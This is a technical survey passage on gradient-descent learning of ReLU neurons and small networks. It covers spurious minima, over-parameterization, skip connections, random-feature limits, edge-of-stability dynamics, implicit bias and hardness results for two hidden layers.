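The saddle between two teachers shows how an extra neuron can help. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) take a spurious minimum and replace one student w with two students, cw and (1 − c)w, where c is between 0 and 1. The output stays the same, but the two students can tilt in opposite directions. If the network's output is too low near the boundary of their active region, tilting them lowers the loss, so the minimum becomes a saddle.

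They proved that at least one student can be split in this way if there are no more students than teachers and the lengths of the students' weight vectors add up to at most k. They then ran gradient descent 500 times for each number of teachers from 6 to 100, using as many students as teachers. Every spurious minimum they found met the condition on the lengths, and splitting any of its neurons turned it into a saddle.

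The theorem covers only points that come from splitting an old minimum, but a wider network can also have new minima. Huang and colleagues found that the surviving families are new minima, because adding a neuron with zero weights to a minimum of a narrower network never produces them.

Safran and colleagues proved that when there are equal numbers of student and teacher neurons, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, so gradient descent converges exponentially once it is close enough. With any extra student neurons, the loss isn't even locally convex there. The extra neurons help gradient descent escape bad minima, but they also remove the usual guarantee of fast convergence near a solution, as they do when there is only one teacher neuron.

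### Minima that no amount of width removes

For some targets, adding neurons to the student network never removes all the spurious minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed such a target with two inputs and three ReLU teacher neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Every student network with three or more neurons has a spurious minimum on this target. Earlier experiments with three teacher neurons found no spurious minima, but the weight vectors in those experiments were perpendicular.

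This point remains a minimum when one of its student neurons is split into any number of copies, because tilting two copies apart raises the loss. The loss rises because the network's output is on average too high along the boundary of that neuron's active region.

A skip connection removes it by linking the inputs directly to the output, which adds a trainable linear function b·x to the network. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that if the teacher neurons' weight vectors lie in one plane and their readout weights are positive, a student with a skip connection and at least as many neurons as the teacher has no spurious minima at which all its readout weights are nonnegative. AI played a substantial part in finding the proofs, which the Lean proof assistant checked.

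The skip connection works by taking over the linear half of every ReLU, which leaves only the absolute values for the neurons to fit. An absolute value is the same for v and −v, so a student that points directly away from its teacher is no longer wrong:

ReLU(−v·x) + v·x = ReLU(v·x).

It therefore doesn't need other students to compensate for it, which suggests that skip connections might also help with Safran and Shamir's perpendicular teachers. The theorem doesn't cover three or more of these teachers, because they don't lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without this restriction, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious equivalent in higher dimensions.

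The theorem describes the loss landscape but doesn't show that gradient descent converges. A skip connection could even slow the start of training. Once it has fit the linear part of the target, the neurons have to learn their directions from the absolute values that remain, which have information exponent 2 instead of 1.

They also show that, with or without the skip connection, at any local minimum with nonnegative readout weights, even a spurious one, the weight vector of every student that contributes to the output lies in the span of the teachers' weight vectors. With 1,000 inputs and three teachers, for instance, the weight vector of such a student at a spurious minimum is in the right three-dimensional space and is wrong only within it.

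### Signs and directions of the teachers

All these ReLU targets have positive readout weights. Negative weights can create bad local minima with as few as two neurons. Sandbrink and colleagues studied two ReLU students without biases, trained on infinitely many Gaussian inputs, with their readout weights always kept at their optimal values. When both teachers had a readout weight of 1, every training path led to the global minimum. When one had a weight of 1 and the other −1, some paths ended at a local minimum where both students matched the same teacher, leaving the other teacher unmatched.

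Under more usual conditions, with finite data, trainable biases and ordinary gradient flow on all the weights, the result reversed, and students did slightly worse when the readout signs were equal. Sandbrink and colleagues suspected that this was because some neurons' kinks had moved beyond the range of the data, as in their experiments with one neuron.

They then compared three kinds of larger teacher networks, with between 2 and 16 neurons and between 2 and 16 inputs:

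- **Maximally dissimilar.** The neurons point in directions as different as possible, and half of the readout weights are 1 and half −1.
- **Standard.** The weights are random and Gaussian, the biases are zero, and each readout weight is randomly 1 or −1.
- **Minimally dissimilar.** All the neurons point into a narrow cone and have a readout weight of 1, with biases spread between −0.5 and 0.5.

In almost every setting, students succeeded most often with maximally dissimilar teachers and least often with minimally dissimilar ones. The results were similar for tanh and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Students succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with more inputs.

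Students can first learn what similar teachers have in common and then separate, as in the analysis by Li and colleagues. This does not necessarily make similar teachers easier to learn, because separating takes longer when the teachers are close together. Students of very different teachers may never need to collapse, since different teachers can attract them from the start.

Directions and signs both mattered. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave the maximally dissimilar teachers equal signs, or the minimally dissimilar ones mixed signs, students did only slightly better than with the original minimally dissimilar teachers. Most failures with equal signs involved neurons driven outside the data, while most failures with mixed signs were minima with every neuron still within it.

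Raising the learning rate of the readout weights and lowering that of the hidden neurons' biases increased the success rate for all three kinds of teacher. This gives the readout weights time to reach the correct sign before the biases move the neurons out of the range of the data. Switching to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, didn't help.

### What a different algorithm can learn

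The traps come from gradient descent, not from a lack of information in the data. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns any sum of k ReLU neurons with positive readout weights and no biases, even when the teacher neurons are arbitrarily close together. The number of examples and the computing time are polynomial in the number of inputs, k and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted squared error. An earlier algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane took time exponential in a power of 1/ε.

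Zheng's algorithm doesn't follow the gradient of the loss. If teacher i has direction uᵢ and readout weight aᵢ, averaging the labels against Hermite polynomials of degree 2j gives, apart from a known constant,

Σ aᵢ uᵢ^(⊗2j),

where the exponent stands for the tensor that contains all products of 2j components of uᵢ. High degrees help to separate similar teachers. Two directions 10 degrees apart have an inner product of 0.985, but the inner product of their hundredth tensor powers is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 0.22.

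A tensor of high degree has too many entries to write down, so the algorithm builds it up one degree at a time and keeps at most k dimensions at each stage. It extracts rough directions from the result, refines them, and then finds the readout weights by solving a convex problem. The final network has at most k + min(k, d) neurons, where d is the number of inputs. For 17 teachers and at least 17 inputs, this gives a limit of 34.

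Safran and Shamir's targets are of this type once the labels are rescaled so that the readout weights add up to 1. Gradient descent failed on these targets in 94% of runs with 20 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons, but Zheng's algorithm is guaranteed to learn them with high probability. The theorem doesn't give the exponents in its polynomials, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is fast enough to use.

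The guarantee also covers label noise that averages to zero at every input. It is much weaker when no network with positive readout weights matches the average label at every input. With k neurons, the bound on the algorithm's squared error against the average labels is then of order k³ times the smallest error any such network can achieve, ignoring logarithms. For 17 neurons, k³ is 4,913, so the bound is useful only when such a network fits the average labels almost exactly.

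## Depth, and one neuron as a test of theories, from 2019

Results about a single neuron can refute a general theory of neural networks but can't confirm one. By 2019, many guarantees for gradient descent applied to very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Yehudai and Shamir showed in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) that these guarantees can't explain how gradient descent learns even one ReLU neuron.

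### A test that random features fail

The guarantees rely on the kernel limit, where the input weights stay close to their random starting values. The output is then approximately

N(x) = Σ uᵢfᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is a random function fixed at the start and training changes only the coefficients uᵢ. This is called a random-feature model. Kernel methods have the same form, but their features measure how similar a new input is to each training input. In both cases the square loss is convex in the coefficients, but the features can't adapt to the target.

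That causes error even for a linear teacher with weights of length 1. Random linear features can only produce weight vectors in their span. With 1,000 inputs and 500 features, the span captures about half of the teacher's squared length, leaving a squared error of about ½. A linear neuron trained by gradient descent converges to the teacher's weights.

For a ReLU teacher, the cost grows exponentially. Yehudai and Shamir assume d Gaussian inputs and a teacher whose weight vector has length d³ and whose bias has size at most 6d⁴ + 1. If r random features reach a squared error of 1/50, then with high probability

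r × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponentially large. For features that start with a random linear map, as in a randomly initialized network of any depth, this holds whatever the teacher's direction. For arbitrary features, including kernels, it holds for at least one teacher.

The proof adds up about 6d² ReLUs with different biases to make a rapidly oscillating wave. A wave along a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, so random features with moderate coefficients can't fit it. If they could fit every ReLU in the sum accurately, they could also fit the wave, so there must be at least one ReLU they can't fit accurately.

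The theorem requires a very precise fit, because the teacher's outputs are typically of size d³. When the teacher's weights are rescaled to length 1, the permitted squared error is 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 100 inputs. A rough fit is much easier. The best linear function plus a constant explains 73% of the variance of a ReLU without a bias. Gradient descent on one such neuron can reach the required precision, since its loss shrinks exponentially.

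The comparison isn't exact, because the hard teacher has a bias and the convergence proofs available in 2019 mostly left biases out. Yehudai and Shamir didn't expect this difference to matter much. Vardi and colleagues later showed that a bias can make a neuron die, although small starting weights prevent this for many teachers.

The theorem rules out an explanation of training, but it doesn't show that wide networks can't learn a single neuron. When the input weights move substantially, as they can in the mean-field limit, neurons can turn towards the teacher. Random features do explain some learning. Yehudai and Shamir used them to prove that wide networks learn low-degree polynomials, but for quadratic polynomials of ten inputs, their theorem assumes a width of more than 10¹⁰⁰ neurons.

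### Large steps and negative biases

One-neuron models can also reproduce effects first seen in large networks. In a direction where the loss has curvature s, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature in real networks often rises to about 2/η and stays near that level, while training continues to make progress. They called this the edge of stability.

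*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the edge of stability with one linear neuron that has an input weight w and a readout weight a. The input is always 1 and the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best output is aw = 0. The loss is a symmetric convex function of aw, scaled to have curvature 1 at zero. Every point with w = 0 is a minimum, where the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is a².

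Suppose η = 0.1 and training starts with a² − w² = 30. Gradient flow keeps this difference constant and ends at w = 0 and a = 5.48, where the curvature is 30. Gradient descent can't settle there because the curvature exceeds 2/η = 20. Near that point, each step multiplies w by about −2, so w alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. These oscillations gradually reduce a, and training settles once a² falls to about 20, so the larger step size leads to a flatter minimum than gradient flow reaches.

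Ahn and colleagues used the same mechanism to explain how ReLU neurons acquire negative biases. In their task, each input consists of Gaussian noise, plus a signal of 3 or −3 in one randomly chosen component. The label is the sign of the signal. The network computes

f(x) = a⁺ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b),

and only a⁺, a⁻ and the shared bias b are trainable. A negative bias makes the neurons ignore small inputs, which filters out much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call these threshold neurons.

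They approximate early training with a "mean model" that tracks b and A = d(a⁺ + a⁻). Let g(b) be the average of ReLU(z + b) for a standard Gaussian z. When A is small, one step multiplies it by about

1 − ηd²g(b)²/2.

At b = 0, where g(b) is 0.399, A starts to jump back and forth if η is above 8π/d². The jumps push the bias down until g(b) is small enough for A to settle.

For 200 inputs, the predicted step-size threshold is 0.00063. Ahn and colleagues trained the network on 300 examples and kept the step size times the number of steps at 10, so that larger steps didn't mean more training time. The bias hardly changed with step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025, but with 0.0025 it fell noticeably while the loss went up and down. At that largest step size, the mean model's final bias is below −0.49, whereas gradient flow from A = 1 would end at about −0.000008.

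Ahn and colleagues proved the transition only for the mean model, but they also saw falling biases and an unsteady loss in a wider two-layer network and in ResNet-18, a deep image classifier. Convergence proofs that use gradient flow, or steps small enough to approximate it, don't cover this behavior. More recent work, such as *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), studies it with bifurcation theory, the mathematics of abrupt changes in a system's behavior.

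### How batch size selects a minimum

The number of examples in each update can also determine where training ends. Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient dynamics of single-neuron autoencoders on orthogonal data*, trained one neuron to reconstruct its input. The neuron outputs w ReLU(w·x), and the training inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. One neuron can't reconstruct them all. The loss is lowest when w has length 1 and is a combination of the training inputs with no negative coefficients, so there are infinitely many global minima.

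Full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all examples, keeps the mixture it starts with. With training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starting weights (0.1, 0.08), it only rescales the weights, to (0.781, 0.625). SGD with one example at a time ended at (1, 0) when the examples alternated, and at (0, 1) in a run with random order.

At (0.781, 0.625), the two examples' gradients average to zero, but neither is zero. With a step size of 0.25, an update on the first example moves the weights to (0.857, 0.530), and an update on the second would move them equally far in the opposite direction. Both gradients are zero only at a single training input, so SGD can stop there.

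In simulations with 100 input dimensions and 80 training inputs, the largest overlap between the final weights and any training input averaged 0.394 for full-batch training and 1.0 for SGD. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SGD converges to a single input, but only for two examples presented in alternating order. According to *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023), any batch size smaller than the full training set leads to a sparse minimum, built from few training inputs.

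The example also complicates a popular explanation, that small batches help because they lead to flatter minima. Both methods end at minima with the same largest curvature, and the sum of the curvatures over all directions is higher for SGD. With 80 training inputs, half of them active at the start, the sum is 1.29 for SGD and 0.80 for the other method.

### Which solution a ReLU neuron chooses

When many weight vectors fit the data, the tendency of training to favor some of them is called its implicit bias. Theorists often try to describe this bias as minimizing some function of the weights, such as their length, among all perfect solutions. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no such description is possible for a single ReLU neuron.

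If the activation is strictly increasing, each label determines one weighted sum. Gradient flow moves the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. Therefore, if it reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its start.

A ReLU neuron can end elsewhere, because inactive examples stop affecting it. Vardi and Shamir use three examples:

- input (3, −1, 0) with label 16;
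- input (4, 2, 0) with label 18;
- input (0, γ, γ) with label 0.

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for every s up to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm has s = 0. Starting from zero weights, gradient flow initially raises the second weight, which activates the neuron on the third example if γ is positive. Gradient flow then lowers the output on that example by making the third weight negative. When the second weight later falls, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example and the third weight stops changing, at about −0.04 for γ = 1 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

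The same weight vectors (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit the data for every γ, but γ changes which one gradient flow finds. If training always minimized some function of the weights, that function would have to take the same value at all the vectors it reaches for different γ. Vardi and Shamir rotate and rescale the example to show that the function would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at the origin.

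An approximate description is still possible. The convergence proofs for realizable labels show that gradient flow never gets farther from a perfect solution. If it starts at zero and reaches zero loss, its final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest solution. In the example with γ = 5, they are only 0.1% longer than the shortest solution. The theorem also doesn't rule out exact descriptions that depend on the data. But since no function of the weights alone gives an exact description for one ReLU neuron, theorists can't expect one to work for ReLU networks in general.

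### What a hidden layer adds

The most familiar limit of one neuron concerns what it can represent. The XOR function is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron's weighted sums, including the bias b, are

- b for (0, 0) and w₁ + w₂ + b for (1, 1), where XOR is 0;
- w₁ + b for (1, 0) and w₂ + b for (0, 1), where XOR is 1.

Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. If the activation never decreases, computing XOR requires both sums in the second pair to be larger than both in the first, which is impossible when the totals are equal. Two ReLU neurons in a hidden layer are enough:

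ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

Further layers change the gradient too. Consider a chain of ten logistic neurons without biases, in which each neuron's output is the next one's input. If zₗ is the weighted sum of neuron l, the slope of the final output with respect to the first weight is

σ′(z₁₀)w₁₀ σ′(z₉)w₉ … σ′(z₂)w₂ σ′(z₁)x.

This is a product of ten activation slopes, nine weights and the input. The logistic slope is at most 0.25, so if all the weights are 1, the product is at most 0.25¹⁰x, or about a millionth of x. The gradient for the last weight contains only one slope. A step size that works for the last weight therefore leaves the first almost unchanged, even though no neuron is saturated.

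Larger weights don't necessarily help. Weights of 4 could make up for slopes of 0.25, but they push the neurons' outputs towards 0.98, where the slope is only 0.019. Biases of −2 would bring the slopes back to 0.25, but only for outputs near 0.5. Active ReLU neurons have a slope of 1, so the product depends only on the weights. It can still be very large or very small. Nine weights of 1.5 multiply to 38, and nine weights of 0.5 multiply to 0.002.

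Layers also change each other's inputs during training. Suppose two ReLU neurons in a chain both have weight 1, the input is 1 and the label is 4. The output is 1, and the gradient for each weight is −3. A gradient descent step with step size 1 changes both weights to 4. Either change alone would give the correct output, but together they raise the output to 16 and the loss from 4.5 to 72.

Theorems about one neuron assume a fixed distribution of inputs, usually centered on zero. Beyond the first layer, the inputs change throughout training, and with ReLU or logistic neurons they are never negative. Yehudai and Shamir saw the angle to the teacher grow when inputs, like these, weren't centered on zero.

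### Hardness with two hidden layers

Gradient descent can learn a single realizable ReLU neuron from a number of Gaussian examples proportional to the input dimension. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that this result doesn't extend to all ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even with Gaussian inputs and no label noise. The table compares the known results for ReLU targets under these conditions.

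| Target | What is known |
|---|---|
| One neuron without a bias | Gradient descent learns it |
| One hidden layer, positive readout weights, no biases | Zheng's algorithm learns it in polynomial time |
| One hidden layer, any readout weights | Some targets are hard for gradient descent |
| Two hidden layers | Some targets are hard for every statistical-query algorithm, and probably for every efficient algorithm |

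The third row comes from *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020). Its lower bound covers gradient descent with the square loss or logistic loss, but not algorithms that use the labels in other ways.

Chen and colleagues proved that, to learn networks with two hidden layers, a statistical-query algorithm needs either more queries than any polynomial in d or extremely precise answers. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these networks if learning with rounding, a problem used in cryptography, is hard.

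The statistical-query proof starts from parities, which generalize XOR to many binary inputs. It constructs a network whose first hidden layer approximately converts each Gaussian input to its sign. The network then computes a parity of some of the signs. A ReLU layer can't make this conversion accurately for inputs near zero, so the network also detects those inputs and outputs zero for them. A learner for these networks could therefore learn parities.

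These are worst-case targets, and their size grows with the number of inputs. If the network's size and the permitted error stay fixed, an earlier algorithm learns ReLU networks without biases at any depth in time polynomial in d. Unless the cryptographic assumption is false, no guarantee as general as the one for a single neuron can hold for two hidden layers, but the hardness result doesn't show that typical deep networks are hard to learn.

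### Single neurons inside a deep network

Parts of the single-neuron analysis reappear in deep networks that start with small weights. Their training often passes from one saddle to another, with a long plateau at each and a sharp drop in the loss between them. At these saddles, some neurons are active while others have incoming and outgoing weights close to zero.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied the small neurons near such a saddle. The active neurons hardly move, so the inputs to each small neuron are nearly fixed. To leading order, the small neurons' contributions to the output add up, so each neuron trains almost independently on the remaining error, weighted by how strongly the later layers pass on its output. Its weights either turn towards a direction that correlates with this error or shrink towards zero.

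The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Training follows gradient flow and starts very close to the saddle.
- The active weights are at a local minimum of the loss when all the small weights are zero.
- Around that minimum, the gradient doesn't vanish too quickly (technically, a Łojasiewicz inequality holds).
- The activation is a power zᵖ, or a ReLU or leaky ReLU raised to at least the fourth power.

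The last condition excludes the ordinary ReLU. It also makes the plateaus long. With the fourth power of the ReLU, for example, halving the initial distance to the saddle makes the small neurons take eight times as long to turn. In experiments, Kumar and Haupt saw networks move on to another saddle, but they didn't prove that this continues throughout training.

Their neuron pursuit algorithm imitates this sequence. It starts by training a small network with one neuron in each layer. It then repeatedly adds a neuron, choosing its position and starting weights to reduce the remaining error, and retrains the whole network. Each addition resembles a single-neuron problem, but retraining lets all the neurons affect each other again.

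The obstacles that slow a single neuron can persist in deep networks. Barzilai and Shamir extended their lower bound for one-pass SGD to targets with several relevant directions and students of any depth. One such target is a product of p bounded, smooth functions with mean zero, each depending on a different one of p perpendicular directions. If each function is a smooth version of the sign function, the product is a soft form of XOR. With d inputs, SGD needs about d^(p−1) steps to learn the product, ignoring logarithmic factors. For four directions and 10,000 inputs, that is 10¹² steps.

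This theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, which rewards outputs that have the same sign as the label. It also requires small steps and gradients that don't depend mainly on rare, extreme examples. Barzilai and Shamir prove the gradient condition for two-layer networks but have to assume it for deeper ones. The number of inputs must also be much larger than the square of the first layer's width, so with 10,000 inputs the first layer must have far fewer than 100 neurons.
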